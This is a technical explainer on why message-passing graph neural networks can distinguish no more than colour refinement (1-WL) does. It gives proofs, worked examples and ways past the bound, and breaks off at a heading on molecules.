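# The Weisfeiler-Leman bound on message-passing neural networks: what it says, where it bites, and three ways past it

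## What are message-passing networks and colour refinement?

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them. The nodes might be atoms joined by bonds in a molecule, or people joined by acquaintance in a social network. Typical questions for such a model include whether a molecule is toxic and whether to recommend a certain person (Schwarzentruber, 2025, *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks*). Toxicity is a property of the whole graph, while a recommendation concerns a single node, and the same kind of network can handle both.

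The leading neural networks for graphs are message-passing neural networks (MPNNs). An MPNN gives every node a state and updates it at each layer from the node's own state and the states of its neighbours. Since 2018 theorists have known a sharp limit on all MPNNs: they can tell apart only those nodes and graphs that colour refinement tells apart. Colour refinement is a procedure from the 1960s, also called the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman test, or 1-WL.

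### Graphs, features and the order of nodes

The basic theory concerns finite, undirected graphs with at most one edge between any two nodes and none from a node to itself. The neighbours of a node $v$, written $N(v)$, are the nodes that share an edge with it, and the degree of $v$ is the number of its neighbours. Each node also has a feature $x_v$, a list of numbers describing it. If the node is an atom, these might encode its element and charge.

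When the data have no node features, every node can start with the same value, such as 1. Huang and Villar (2022), in *A Short Tutorial on the Weisfeiler-Lehman Test and Its Variants*, call such nodes anonymous. They also mention the alternative of giving each node its own identifier, which makes a network more powerful. But these identifiers often come from the arbitrary order in which the nodes are listed.

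A computer typically stores a graph as an adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and a 0 otherwise. Listing the nodes in a different order can change the matrix, but it doesn't change the graph. For example, a path of five nodes has 60 different adjacency matrices. A network on graphs ought to give the same answer for every matrix of the same graph. Grohe (2021) points out in *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* that this would be difficult to ensure with an ordinary feed-forward network trained on adjacency matrices. Graph neural networks guarantee it by design.

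The guarantee has an exact form. Two graphs $G$ and $H$ are isomorphic if some one-to-one relabelling of the nodes turns $G$ into $H$ and preserves edges and features. A function that assigns one value to a whole graph is invariant if isomorphic graphs always get the same value. For a function $f$ that assigns a value to each node, the matching property is equivariance. It requires that for every relabelling $\pi$

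$$f(\pi(G), \pi(v)) = f(G, v),$$

so that the outputs move with the nodes. If node 3 becomes node 5 in a new listing, the value that stood at 3 now stands at 5.

A node's neighbours have no particular order either, but it matters how many of them are alike, so a carbon atom with three hydrogen neighbours differs from one with two. We therefore collect their states in a multiset, where order does not matter but repetitions count. In double-brace notation, $\{\!\{H, O\}\!\} = \{\!\{O, H\}\!\}$, but $\{\!\{H, H, H\}\!\} \neq \{\!\{H, H\}\!\}$.

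### The message-passing layer

Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, set out the MPNN framework and fitted at least eight earlier models into it. Write $h_v^{(t)}$ for the state of node $v$ after $t$ layers, with $h_v^{(0)} = x_v$, and $e_{vw}$ for a feature of the edge between $v$ and $w$, such as the type of a chemical bond. One layer then computes

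$$m_v^{(t+1)} = \sum_{w \in N(v)} M_t\big(h_v^{(t)}, h_w^{(t)}, e_{vw}\big), \qquad h_v^{(t+1)} = U_t\big(h_v^{(t)}, m_v^{(t+1)}\big).$$

The message function $M_t$ produces one vector for each neighbour, and the update function $U_t$ computes the new state from the old state and the sum of these vectors. Both functions have learned parameters. Gilmer and colleagues wrote the equations for undirected graphs and called it trivial to extend them to directed multigraphs, whose edges have a direction and may run in parallel between the same two nodes. The formula does extend easily, but on a directed graph the designer has to decide whether $N(v)$ holds the nodes with an edge into $v$, the nodes that $v$ has an edge to, or both.

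Later authors allow other ways of merging than the sum. If one leaves out the edge features, the layer becomes

$$h_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{UPD}^{(t)}\Big(h_v^{(t-1)},\ \mathrm{AGG}^{(t)}\big(\{\!\{h_u^{(t-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\!\}\big)\Big),$$

where AGG, the aggregation function, may be any function of a multiset. The order of the neighbours cannot affect the result, because AGG never receives an order. Nor can the names of the nodes, because the same AGG and the same UPD serve at every node (they may differ from one layer to the next). So each layer is equivariant, and a stack of layers is too.

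In a simple message-passing network, each layer adds the states of a node's neighbours to the node's own state. On a path with nodes a, b, c, d, e in a row, all starting at 1, the states are 2, 3, 3, 3, 2 after one layer and 5, 8, 9, 8, 5 after two. After $t$ layers, a node's state can depend only on what lies within $t$ edges of it, so one layer cannot distinguish b, c and d, which each have two neighbours.

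What happens after the last layer depends on the question. For a prediction about a node, the network applies one more function to that node's final state. For a prediction about the graph, a readout function first merges the final states of all nodes, once more as a multiset:

$$h_G = \mathrm{READOUT}\big(\{\!\{h_v^{(L)} : v \in V\}\!\}\big),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $V$ the set of nodes. With a sum as the readout, the two-layer network on the path gives 35.

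Several familiar architectures are instances of this scheme. The entries below for GCN, GraphSAGE and GIN follow *How Powerful Are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018), which introduced GIN. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a multilayer perceptron is a small feed-forward network.

| Model | Merging the neighbours' states | Forming the new state |
|---|---|---|
| GCN (graph convolutional network) | mean over the neighbours and the node itself | linear map, then ReLU |
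| GraphSAGE, pooling variant | linear map and ReLU on each state, then the largest value in each coordinate | linear map of the old state and the merged vector, placed end to end |
| GAT (graph attention network) | weighted sum, each weight computed from the states at both ends of the edge | linear map, then a nonlinear function |
| GIN (graph isomorphism network) | sum | multilayer perceptron applied to $(1+\varepsilon)$ times the old state plus the sum |

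In GAT, a neighbour's weight depends on both its own state and the receiving node's, so the aggregation needs access to both. To allow for this, Vasileiou, Jegelka and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks*, define AGG on the multiset of pairs $(h_v, h_u)$. This does not enlarge the class of possible layers, because $h_v$ and the multiset of the $h_u$ determine the pairs.

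GCN fits the MPNN definition less neatly. Its original form weights each neighbour by the degrees of the two nodes, so *Let's Agree to Degree* (2020) puts it in a separate class of "degree-aware" MPNNs, whose messages depend on degrees as well as states. An ordinary MPNN can make up the difference with about one extra layer, which computes each node's degree by summing a 1 from every neighbour. Later layers can then use the degree like any other part of the state.

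### Colour refinement

Colour refinement runs on the same graphs and replaces the vectors by colours, which are simply labels. At the start the colour of a node is its feature, $c^{(0)}(v) = x_v$. In each round every node gets a new colour made of its old colour and the multiset of its neighbours' old colours:

$$c^{(t)}(v) = \Big(c^{(t-1)}(v),\ \{\!\{c^{(t-1)}(w) : w \in N(v)\}\!\}\Big).$$

A round of colour refinement is an MPNN layer that outputs its two inputs unchanged, as a pair containing the node's current colour and the multiset of its neighbours' colours. Two nodes have equal colours after a round exactly when they had equal colours before it and the same number of neighbours of each colour. These colours would soon become very long if written out in full, so implementations give each distinct pair a short new name.

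Each node's new colour contains its old one, so nodes that receive different colours never share a colour again. Each round can therefore only split groups of same-coloured nodes or leave them unchanged. The procedure stops at the first round that splits no group, and the resulting grouping is the stable colouring.

On the path of five nodes, with no features, it goes as follows.

| Round | a | b | c | d | e |
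|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | white | white | white | white | white |
| 1 | red | blue | blue | blue | red |
| 2 | red | green | blue | green | red |
| 3 | red | green | blue | green | red |

In round 1, each end has one white neighbour and every other node has two, so the ends turn red and the rest turn blue. In round 2, b and d each have one red and one blue neighbour, while both neighbours of c are blue, so b and d turn green and c stays blue. Round 3 changes nothing, because both red nodes have one green neighbour, both green nodes have one red and one blue neighbour, and c is alone in its group. The stable colouring has three classes, {a, e}, {b, d} and {c}, and the numbers 5, 8, 9, 8, 5 from the plain network above group the nodes the same way.

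Kiefer and McKay (2020), in *The Iteration Number of Colour Refinement*, report that a path of $n$ nodes takes $\lfloor (n-1)/2 \rfloor$ rounds to reach its stable colouring, because the difference between the end nodes and the rest spreads inwards by one node per round. A path of five nodes therefore takes two rounds. No graph with $n$ nodes can need more than $n-1$ rounds, since each round before the last must create at least one new group, and Kiefer and McKay constructed infinitely many graphs that need exactly that many. Random graphs almost always need just two. An MPNN needs as many layers to output the stable colouring as colour refinement needs rounds to reach it.

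Colour refinement is older than the 1968 paper by Boris Weisfeiler and Andrei Leman, after whom it is usually named. One of its first appearances was in a 1960s paper on chemical information systems. *An Optimal Lower Bound on the Number of Variables for Graph Identification* (Cai, Fürer and Immerman, 1992) still introduces it as "naive vertex classification" before renaming it the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Lehman method. The 1968 paper chiefly describes the two-dimensional version, which colours ordered pairs of nodes instead of single nodes. Sources differ on how much credit Weisfeiler and Leman should get for the simpler test. According to the lecture slides *Weisfeiler-Lemanov algoritam* (Marciuš, 2024), the 1968 paper opens with the one-dimensional labelling and devotes the rest to the two-dimensional one.

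### Comparing two graphs

The Weisfeiler-Leman test checks whether two graphs are isomorphic. It runs colour refinement on both at once, using the same names for the same colours, and counts the nodes of each colour in each graph. An isomorphism preserves the starting colours and maps the neighbours of a node to the neighbours of its image, so by induction it preserves the colours of every round. Isomorphic graphs therefore have equal counts, so if the counts differ, the graphs are not isomorphic.

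Marciuš gives an example of two graphs that each have five nodes and six edges. One is a house, a square with a triangle on top. In the other, two nodes are each connected to the remaining three, with no other edges. After one round the colour counts agree, because both graphs have two nodes of degree 3 and three of degree 2. The second round distinguishes them, because all three nodes of degree 2 in the other graph have two neighbours of degree 3, while in the house only the roof tip does and each bottom corner has one.

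Two graphs can end with the same colour counts without being isomorphic. The standard example, which Grohe uses, is a hexagon and a pair of separate triangles. Both graphs have six nodes, and every node has two neighbours. All nodes start white, so each has two white neighbours and the first round doesn't split them. Both graphs end with six nodes of the same colour, although only the hexagon is connected.

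The chance that the test fails to separate two random non-isomorphic graphs on $n$ nodes goes to zero as $n$ grows, and it never fails on trees (connected graphs without cycles), as Schwarzentruber notes. But real graphs are not drawn at random, and molecules in particular contain many rings.

### Symmetry

The failures involve symmetry and regularity, which are easy to confuse. An automorphism of a graph is an isomorphism from the graph to itself, or a relabelling of the nodes that preserves edges and features. The path of five nodes has two automorphisms. One leaves every node in place, and the other reverses the path, exchanging a with e and b with d. The hexagon without features has twelve, six rotations (counting the one that moves nothing) and six reflections.

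The orbit of a node is the set of all nodes that automorphisms can carry it to. On the path, the orbits are {a, e}, {b, d} and {c}. These are also the classes of the stable colouring, which is the best result colour refinement can achieve. Kiefer, in *The Logic Behind Colour Refinement*, describes the procedure as arguably the most straightforward combinatorial way to distinguish nodes from different orbits. On the hexagon, a rotation can carry any node to any other, so all six nodes form one orbit. Such a graph is called vertex-transitive. Two separate triangles are also vertex-transitive, since exchanging the triangles is an automorphism.

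A graph is regular if all its nodes have the same degree. The hexagon is regular of degree 2, but the path is not regular, because its ends have one neighbour and its other nodes have two. Every vertex-transitive graph is regular, since an automorphism maps each node to one with the same number of neighbours. But a regular graph need not be vertex-transitive. In the disjoint union of a triangle and a square, every node has two neighbours, but no automorphism maps a node of the triangle to a node of the square, because only the triangle's nodes lie on a cycle of length three.

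On any regular graph without features, colour refinement "cannot even get started", as Cai and colleagues put it. It gives all nodes one colour, whether they form one orbit or several. Even a connected graph can have several orbits that share a colour. Marciuš gives an example, built from a separate triangle and square by removing all their edges and joining every pair of nodes that had no edge between them. Each of the seven nodes has four neighbours, so colour refinement gives them all the same colour, although the automorphisms divide them into an orbit of three and an orbit of four.

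## Why can no message-passing network distinguish more than colour refinement does?

Every MPNN, whatever its weights and number of layers, also gives all seven nodes of that last graph the same state. Two groups independently proved the theorem behind this in 2018 and published it in 2019. Morris, Ritzert and colleagues (2018) proved it for nodes in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural*, and Xu and colleagues proved it for whole graphs.

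### The upper bound

Take any MPNN that starts from the same node features as colour refinement, and any two nodes $v$ and $w$, in one graph or in two. The theorem for nodes is that for every $t$

$$c^{(t)}(v) = c^{(t)}(w) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad h_v^{(t)} = h_w^{(t)}.$$

In words, nodes with the same colour after $t$ rounds have the same state after $t$ layers.

The proof goes by induction on $t$. Before the first layer, a node's colour and its state are both simply its feature, so nodes with equal colours have equal states. Now suppose the claim holds after $t-1$ layers, and let $v$ and $w$ have the same colour after $t$ rounds. That colour is a pair, so both of its parts agree:

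$$c^{(t-1)}(v) = c^{(t-1)}(w), \qquad \{\!\!\{c^{(t-1)}(u) : u \in N(v)\}\!\!\} = \{\!\!\{c^{(t-1)}(u) : u \in N(w)\}\!\!\}.$$

The first equation and the induction hypothesis imply that $v$ and $w$ had the same state after $t-1$ layers. The second equation implies that the neighbours of $v$ can be paired one-to-one with neighbours of $w$ of the same colour. Paired nodes also have the same state by the induction hypothesis, so the two multisets of neighbours' states are equal. AGG therefore returns the same result at $v$ and $w$. UPD then receives the same two inputs at both nodes and returns the same new state, which proves the claim for $t$.

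The proof assumes only that AGG and UPD give equal outputs for equal inputs, so it covers networks of any width and even functions that no computer could evaluate. Training cannot help, because it only chooses among functions that the theorem already covers. Depth helps up to a point, since $t$ layers correspond to $t$ rounds, but once colour refinement has reached its stable colouring, further layers cannot split any group. The path of five nodes reaches its stable colouring after two rounds, so a network with a thousand layers can divide it into no more groups than a network with two.

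The theorem for whole graphs follows. Nodes with the same colour have the same state, so the state after $L$ layers is a function of the colour after $L$ rounds. If two graphs have the same number of nodes of each colour, they have the same multiset of final states, and READOUT returns the same output for both. So if an MPNN gives two graphs different outputs, the Weisfeiler-Leman test distinguishes them. The hexagon and the two triangles get the same output from every MPNN.

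Grohe notes that these results extend to directed graphs with labelled edges. Colour refinement then has to record each edge's direction and label along with the neighbour's colour, and the same induction applies.

Xu and colleagues also compared several trained MPNNs with the WL subtree kernel, which classifies graphs by counting the nodes of each colour in each round. On nine datasets, the networks never fitted the training graphs better than the kernel. Poor training can also make a network fit worse than the kernel, so the comparison illustrates the bound but doesn't add to the proof.

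### When a network matches the test

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Xu and colleagues proved that an MPNN with enough layers distinguishes every pair of graphs that the test distinguishes, provided that AGG, UPD and READOUT are all injective.

The proof is a second induction, which shows that different colours lead to different states. Suppose this holds after $t-1$ layers, and let $v$ and $w$ get different colours in round $t$. Then either their old colours differed, or the multisets of their neighbours' old colours did. If their old colours differed, so did their old states. If the multisets of colours differed, so did the multisets of states, and an injective AGG gives different results for them. Either way UPD receives different inputs, and because it is injective it returns different states.

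Pluska and Malhotra (2025), in *On Local Limits of Sparse Random Graphs*, put the two directions together: two nodes have the same colour after $k$ rounds exactly when every MPNN with $k$ layers gives them the same output. Some quite plain networks reach the limit. Morris and colleagues showed that for any given graph a layer of the form

$$h_v^{(t)} = \sigma\Big(h_v^{(t-1)} W_1^{(t)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(t-1)} W_2^{(t)}\Big)$$

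can reproduce the colours of every round, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices of learned weights. The weights have to be suitable ones, and different starting features have to be linearly independent vectors.

### Why GIN uses a sum

To match colour refinement, a network needs an aggregation function that is injective on multisets. GIN relies on a lemma by Xu and colleagues, which shows that a sum is enough if a suitable function $f$ first encodes each state.

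Suppose that one can number the possible states 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that every node has fewer than $N$ neighbours. Write $Z(x)$ for the number of state $x$ and let

$$f(x) = N^{-Z(x)}.$$

Then the sum of $f(x)$ over a multiset determines the multiset. For example, take $N = 10$ and number hydrogen 1, carbon 2 and oxygen 3, so that the codes are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. An atom whose neighbours are three hydrogens and one oxygen gets the sum 0.301. The digits after the decimal point are the counts of hydrogen, carbon and oxygen, in that order. No digit can overflow into the next, because the atom has fewer than ten neighbours.

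Since the sum determines the multiset, any function of the multiset is also a function of the sum. In GIN, a multilayer perceptron at each layer learns both the function to apply to the sum and the encoding for the next layer.

Without an encoding, different multisets can have the same sum. For example, $\{\!\{1,1,1,1,1\}\!\}$ and $\{\!\{2,3\}\!\}$ both add up to 5. Xu and colleagues showed that applying a single linear map followed by ReLU before summing doesn't separate them either, if the map has no constant term. All the numbers are positive, so each output coordinate is either zero for all of them or proportional to them, and the totals are equal again. A constant term can separate this pair, since subtracting 1 before applying ReLU makes the totals 0 and 3. But a single layer with a constant term still cannot approximate every function of a multiset, which is why GIN uses a perceptron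 with more than one layer.

No encoding is good enough for a mean or a maximum. The table below encodes a red neighbour $r$ as $(1,0)$ and a green neighbour $g$ as $(0,1)$, and takes the maximum in each coordinate.

| Two neighbourhoods | Sum | Mean | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{\!\{r,r\}\!\}$ and $\{\!\{r,r,r\}\!\}$ | (2, 0) and (3, 0) | (1, 0) for both | (1, 0) for both |
| $\{\!\{r,g\}\!\}$ and $\{\!\{r,g,g\}\!\}$ | (1, 1) and (1, 2) | (1/2, 1/2) and (1/3, 2/3) | (1, 1) for both |
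| $\{\!\{r,g\}\!\}$ and $\{\!\{r,r,g,g\}\!\}$ | (1, 1) and (2, 2) | (1/2, 1/2) for both | (1, 1) for both |

A mean preserves the proportions of the states but not their number. A maximum preserves at best the set of states that occur. GAT has the same weakness as the mean because its weights add up to one. Two identical neighbours therefore give the same result as three.

If all nodes start with the same feature, a network that aggregates by mean or maximum gives the same state to every node that has neighbours, in every graph. Xu and colleagues saw this effect on two datasets of Reddit discussion threads, in which nodes are users and edges are replies. All nodes had the same feature, and the task was to classify each thread by the community it came from. Networks with mean aggregation scored 50.0% on the two-class dataset and 20.0% on the five-class one, no better than guessing. The version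 of GIN with $\varepsilon = 0$ scored 92.4% and 57.5%. With node degrees as features, the mean-aggregation networks scored 71.2% and 41.3%.

Where nodes carry informative features, the choice of aggregation mattered much less. On a dataset of proteins, the same GIN scored 76.2% and its counterpart with mean aggregation scored 75.5%. On a set of chemical compounds labelled by whether they cause cancer in rats, GIN scored 64.6% and the mean network 66.6%. Differences this small are weak evidence, because Xu and colleagues chose the number of training epochs using the same accuracy they report. They suggest that a mean is as powerful as a sum when features are diverse and rarely repeat. For the social datasets, they also used a mean as GIN's readout because it gave better test results. A mean is not injective, so these GINs did not satisfy the conditions of the paper's theorem.

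An injective AGG is still not enough, because UPD must also distinguish the node's own state from its neighbours' states. Carbon monoxide, for example, has one carbon atom bonded to one oxygen atom. If a layer adds a node's own code to the sum of its neighbours' codes, both atoms get $f(\mathrm{C}) + f(\mathrm{O})$, so two nodes that started with different features now have the same state.

The factor $1+\varepsilon$ on the node's own term in GIN prevents this, because it makes the results for the two atoms differ by $\varepsilon\,(f(\mathrm{C}) - f(\mathrm{O}))$. Any irrational $\varepsilon$ works for all neighbourhoods of bounded size. If two nodes with different states got the same result, $\varepsilon$ times a nonzero rational number would equal a rational number, which is impossible. In the experiments, though, GIN with $\varepsilon$ fixed at zero fitted the training data as well as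 GIN with a learned $\varepsilon$ and did slightly better on test data.

### What the proof assumes

*Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem and lists its assumptions, all of which the proof uses. The network must apply the same functions at every node, the weight of a message may depend only on the colours at the two ends of the edge, the starting features may not contain node identifiers, and the readout may use only the multiset of final states.

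The induction step requires all nodes to use the same functions. If node 3 had its own update function, it could get a different state from node 5 even when both received the same inputs, but the network would no longer be equivariant.

The first step of the induction requires the network and the test to start from the same features. A network that also receives an identifier or a random number for each node can separate nodes that have the same colour. If the identifiers come from an arbitrary listing of the nodes, the network is no longer equivariant. Random numbers change the output from run to run, but Grohe points out that its probability distribution remains invariant and that networks with random starting states can express every invariant function of graphs.

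Giving a network each node's degree as an extra feature does not help, because colour refinement computes degree in its first round. For features that do help, the theorem holds again if colour refinement receives them too, but with a higher limit. If every node in a graph has a different feature, one round records exactly which features are adjacent to which, so the test distinguishes any two such graphs that are not isomorphic. The theorem therefore restricts networks most on graphs with few or repetitive features, and it may rule out nothing on richly labelled data.

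Some networks give every node a summary of all node states at each layer. A node of a triangle and a node of a hexagon can then get different states, because counting 1 for each node gives a sum of 3 in the triangle and 6 in the hexagon. *Universality and Approximation Rates of Graph Neural Networks with Random Features* (2026) gives further examples. But the summary does not help distinguish two graphs that colour refinement fails to separate, because their node states form the same multiset and so produce the same summary. It also cannot distinguish nodes of the same colour within a single graph, because they all receive the same summary. Grohe uses the name "1-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman algorithm" only for the version of colour refinement that corresponds to these networks.

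A network can distinguish more than colour refinement does if it also uses a number computed from all the edges of the graph. Navuluru and colleagues give the example of two graphs with six nodes, each of degree 3. One is a triangular prism, and the other joins each of three nodes to each of three others. Colour refinement gives all twelve nodes the same colour. The prism has two triangles and the other graph has none, so a network that sends the number of triangles to every node distinguishes them. This number does not depend on the order of the nodes, so the bound comes from the restriction to local messages between nodes that all run the same functions, and not from invariance alone.

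A readout that uses the edges as well as the final states can exceed the bound in the same way. *Breaking Symmetry Bottlenecks in GNN Readouts* (2026) uses such a readout and leaves the message-passing layers unchanged.

Navuluru and colleagues single out three ways of escape that each drop one assumption and keep the rest:

- assign states to tuples of nodes or to subgraphs instead of single nodes
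- add positions, structural information or identifiers to the starting features
- weight messages by something that the colours do not determine, such as the number of triangles that contain the edge

They add that the list is not exhaustive, since the broadcast triangle count is not on it.

*A Tight Expressivity Hierarchy for GNN-Based Entity Resolution in Master Data Management* (2026) describes three additions meant to overcome the limits of the test. Ego IDs change the starting features. Port numbers give edges labels, which need not be determined by the nodes' colours. Reverse message passing lets a node in a directed graph also collect states along its outgoing edges.

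### Size, precision and training

The upper bound holds for every MPNN, but the converse guarantees only that some MPNN matches the test. Its proof does not show that training will find that network. Franco, Moura and colleagues (2026) therefore call the assumption of injective functions an idealisation in *Message-passing graph persistence*.

Computer arithmetic is one obstacle. In the encoding with $N = 10$, the twentieth state has the code $10^{-20}$. A standard 64-bit floating-point number holds about 16 significant digits, so adding this code to 0.1 leaves 0.1 unchanged, and the sum does not register the neighbour. Colour refinement can lose information in the same way when it is computed in floating point. *Scaling Weisfeiler-Leman Expressiveness Analysis to Massive Graphs with GPUs* (2026) warns of such losses on large graphs and uses integers instead.

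No network with a fixed width and finite precision matches even the first round of colour refinement on all graphs, whatever encoding it uses. If a state consists of $d$ numbers with $b$ bits each, it can take at most $2^{db}$ values. A star is a graph in which one centre is joined to some number of leaves, and colour refinement gives the centres of stars of different sizes different colours after one round. Among $2^{db}+1$ stars of different sizes, the network must give at least two centres the same state.

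In the original constructions of networks that match colour refinement on graphs with at most $n$ nodes, the number of coordinates in each state grows in proportion to $n$. *Exponentially Improving the Complexity of Simulating the Weisfeiler-Lehman Test* (Aamand, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives a much smaller network, in which nodes exchange messages of only $O(\log n)$ bits and the number of parameters in the update function grows like a power of $\log n$. The construction is randomised and matches colour refinement with high probability rather than with certainty. The paper also proves that message length and network size must grow at least logarithmically in $n$, so little further improvement is possible.

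Bravo, Kozachinskiy and Rojas (2024), in *On dimensionality of feature vectors in MPNNs*, reached the seemingly opposite result that one number per node is enough for graphs of every size. They gave a simple proof of a theorem that Amir and colleagues had found in 2023. The theorem requires the activation function, the nonlinear function that a network applies after each linear map, to be analytic but not a polynomial. A function is analytic if a power series describes it near every point. The sigmoid and the sine qualify, but ReLU does not because it has a kink at zero. Daniëls and Geerts (2024), in *A note on the VC dimension of 1-dimensional GNNs*, report that Khalife and Basu proved that no network of fixed size with polynomial activations works for all graphs.

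The two sets of results are compatible because Bravo and colleagues allow each state to be a single exact real number, which can hold unlimited information. On a physical computer, that number would need more digits as the graphs grew. Their theorem also fixes the number of rounds in advance. A path of $n$ nodes needs about $n/2$ rounds, so a network with a fixed number of layers cannot produce the stable colouring of every path, even with exact arithmetic.

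It therefore matters whether a theorem provides one network for all graphs or a new network for each case. Morris and colleagues choose the weights after fixing the graph. *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes* (2026) notes the same limitation in one of its own constructions, a network that separates a chosen pair of graphs but depends on the pair. For some tasks, the network's size must also grow faster than logarithmically. *Quantum Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports Loukas's result that, under suitable assumptions, MPNNs need depth and width that grow polynomially with $n$ to solve several classical graph problems.

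Matching the test also doesn't guarantee that a network will predict well on new graphs. Learning theorists often study this through the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of models can label in every possible way. A class with a low VC dimension cannot fit arbitrary labels, so a good fit to the training data is better evidence that the model has found a real pattern. Daniëls and Geerts proved that the VC dimension is infinite even for MPNNs with one layer and one number per node, if the graphs can be arbitrarily large.

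One of their constructions stores the desired labels of $b$ graphs as the binary digits of a single parameter $\gamma$. For every number of up to $b$ binary digits whose $j$-th digit is 1, the $j$-th graph contains one node whose degree is that number plus two. The remaining nodes have degree 1 and only supply the neighbours that these degrees require. The network outputs 1 if some node has degree $\gamma + 2$, and 0 otherwise, so its output for the $j$-th graph is the $j$-th digit of $\gamma$. Changing $\gamma$ alone can therefore give the $b$ graphs any labels. The graphs grow exponentially in $b$ and $\gamma$ needs $b$ bits, so this worst case does not predict how often a trained network will err on molecules or social networks.

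## Why do all nodes of a vertex-transitive graph get one colour, and when is that a failure?

Colour refinement gives all nodes of a vertex-transitive graph the same colour, so every MPNN gives them the same state. Within one such graph this is correct, because every equivariant function also gives them the same value. But colour refinement also gives one colour to all nodes of some graphs with no symmetry, and it can give the same colour to all nodes of two non-isomorphic graphs.

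### Two proofs

The first proof uses symmetry. Let $\pi$ be an automorphism of a graph. For every node $v$ and every round $t$,

$$c^{(t)}(\pi(v)) = c^{(t)}(v).$$

An automorphism $\pi$ is an isomorphism from the graph to itself, so the induction that gives isomorphic graphs equal colour counts also shows that $v$ and $\pi(v)$ have the same colour in every round. Their starting colours agree because $\pi$ preserves features. In each later round, $\pi$ matches the neighbours of $v$ with equally coloured neighbours of $\pi(v)$, so the new colours agree too. In a vertex-transitive graph, some automorphism maps any node to any other, so all nodes have the same colour in every round. Morris, Cuenca Grau and Horrocks (2024), in *Orbit-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks*, prove the contrapositive, that if two nodes ever get different colours, no automorphism maps one to the other.

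The second proof uses only degrees and features. Suppose every node has $d$ neighbours and the same feature, as in every vertex-transitive graph. All nodes then start with the same colour. If they still share a colour $c$ after $t-1$ rounds, each node's colour in round $t$ is determined by $c$ and a multiset of $d$ copies of $c$, so they share a colour again.

A graph without features keeps a single colour exactly when it is regular, as *The Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm and Recognition of Graph Properties* (Fuhlbrück, Köbler and colleagues, 2020) notes. The second proof shows that regular graphs keep one colour, and the converse holds because round 1 separates nodes of different degrees.

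### A graph with one colour and no symmetry

The Frucht graph, which Robert Frucht described in 1949, is regular but has no automorphism except the one that leaves every node in place. It consists of a ring of twelve nodes, numbered in order, plus the edges 1–8, 2–12, 3–11, 4–6, 5–10 and 7–9. Every node has three neighbours, so colour refinement gives all twelve the same colour.

One can check by hand that the graph's only automorphism is the identity. The graph has three triangles, {12, 1, 2}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}, and only nodes 3, 10 and 11 lie outside them. An automorphism maps triangles to triangles, so it permutes 3, 10 and 11 among themselves. Node 11 is adjacent to both 3 and 10, which are not adjacent to each other, so 11 is fixed, and so is its remaining neighbour, 12. The other neighbours of 12 are 1 and 2. Only 2 has a neighbour outside the triangles, node 3, so 1, 2 and 3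 are all fixed. Since 3 and 11 are fixed, 10 is too. Node 4 is the last neighbour of 3, and node 8 is the last neighbour of 1, so both are fixed. Of the two remaining neighbours of 10, 5 and 9, only 5 is adjacent to 4, so both are fixed. The last two nodes, 6 and 7, are fixed because only 6 is adjacent to 4.

The Frucht graph therefore has twelve orbits but only one colour. If each node starts with a feature that records whether it lies in a triangle, colour refinement follows much the same steps as the argument above and gives all twelve nodes different colours.

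### When one colour is correct

Let $v$ and $w$ be nodes in the same orbit of a graph $G$, and let $\pi$ be an automorphism with $\pi(v) = w$. For any equivariant function $f$,

$$f(G, w) = f(\pi(G), \pi(v)) = f(G, v).$$

The first equation holds because $\pi(G) = G$, and the second is the definition of equivariance. The argument doesn't depend on message passing, so it also applies to networks that assign states to tuples of nodes and to functions that no network could compute.

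MPNNs therefore cannot distinguish the nodes of a vertex-transitive graph, but this is not a weakness. On a hexagon without features, any rule that labels the six nodes differently must depend on the order in which they are listed. The single colour is a failure on the Frucht graph, where an equivariant function can give the twelve nodes twelve different values, but an MPNN cannot even separate the nine nodes in triangles from the other three.

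### A hexagon and two triangles

Colour refinement can also fail to distinguish two different vertex-transitive graphs, such as a hexagon and a pair of separate triangles. All twelve nodes start with the same colour, and each has two neighbours of that colour, so refinement never splits them.

An MPNN follows the same course with states in place of colours. If every node starts with the feature $x$, then $h^{(0)} = x$ and

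$$h^{(t)} = \mathrm{UPD}^{(t)}\Big(h^{(t-1)},\ \mathrm{AGG}^{(t)}\big(\{\!\{h^{(t-1)}, h^{(t-1)}\}\!\}\big)\Big)$$

at all twelve nodes. In the plain network that adds the neighbours' states to a node's own, the states are 1, 3, 9 and 27 after zero to three layers. A sum readout then gives 162 for both graphs.

More layers do not help. After three layers, information from node a has gone round its triangle and returned to a, but the message carries only a state, which does not mark a as the node where it began. Tracing the messages backwards from node 1 or from node a gives the same tree, in which the starting node has two neighbours, each of these has two neighbours, and so on. Papp and Wattenhofer (2022), in *A Theoretical Comparison of Graph Neural Network Extensions*, compare trees in the same way for another pair of graphs. Corresponding nodes have the same tree, so every MPNN gives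 them the same state.

The two graphs above differ in whether they are connected, but colour refinement can also fail to separate two connected graphs. The complement of a graph has the same nodes and joins exactly the pairs that the original does not. The complement of the hexagon is the triangular prism, and the complement of the two triangles is $K_{3,3}$, which joins each of three nodes to each of three others. Both complements are connected and vertex-transitive, and colour refinement cannot separate them. However, the prism can be drawn without crossing edges and $K_{3,3}$ cannot. Labelling the nodes so that adjacent ones differ takes two labels in $K_{3,3}$ and three in the prism. Together, the two pairs of graphs show that no MPNN can decide in general whether a graph is connected, whether it can be drawn without crossings, or whether two labels are enough to make adjacent nodes differ.

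### Molecules

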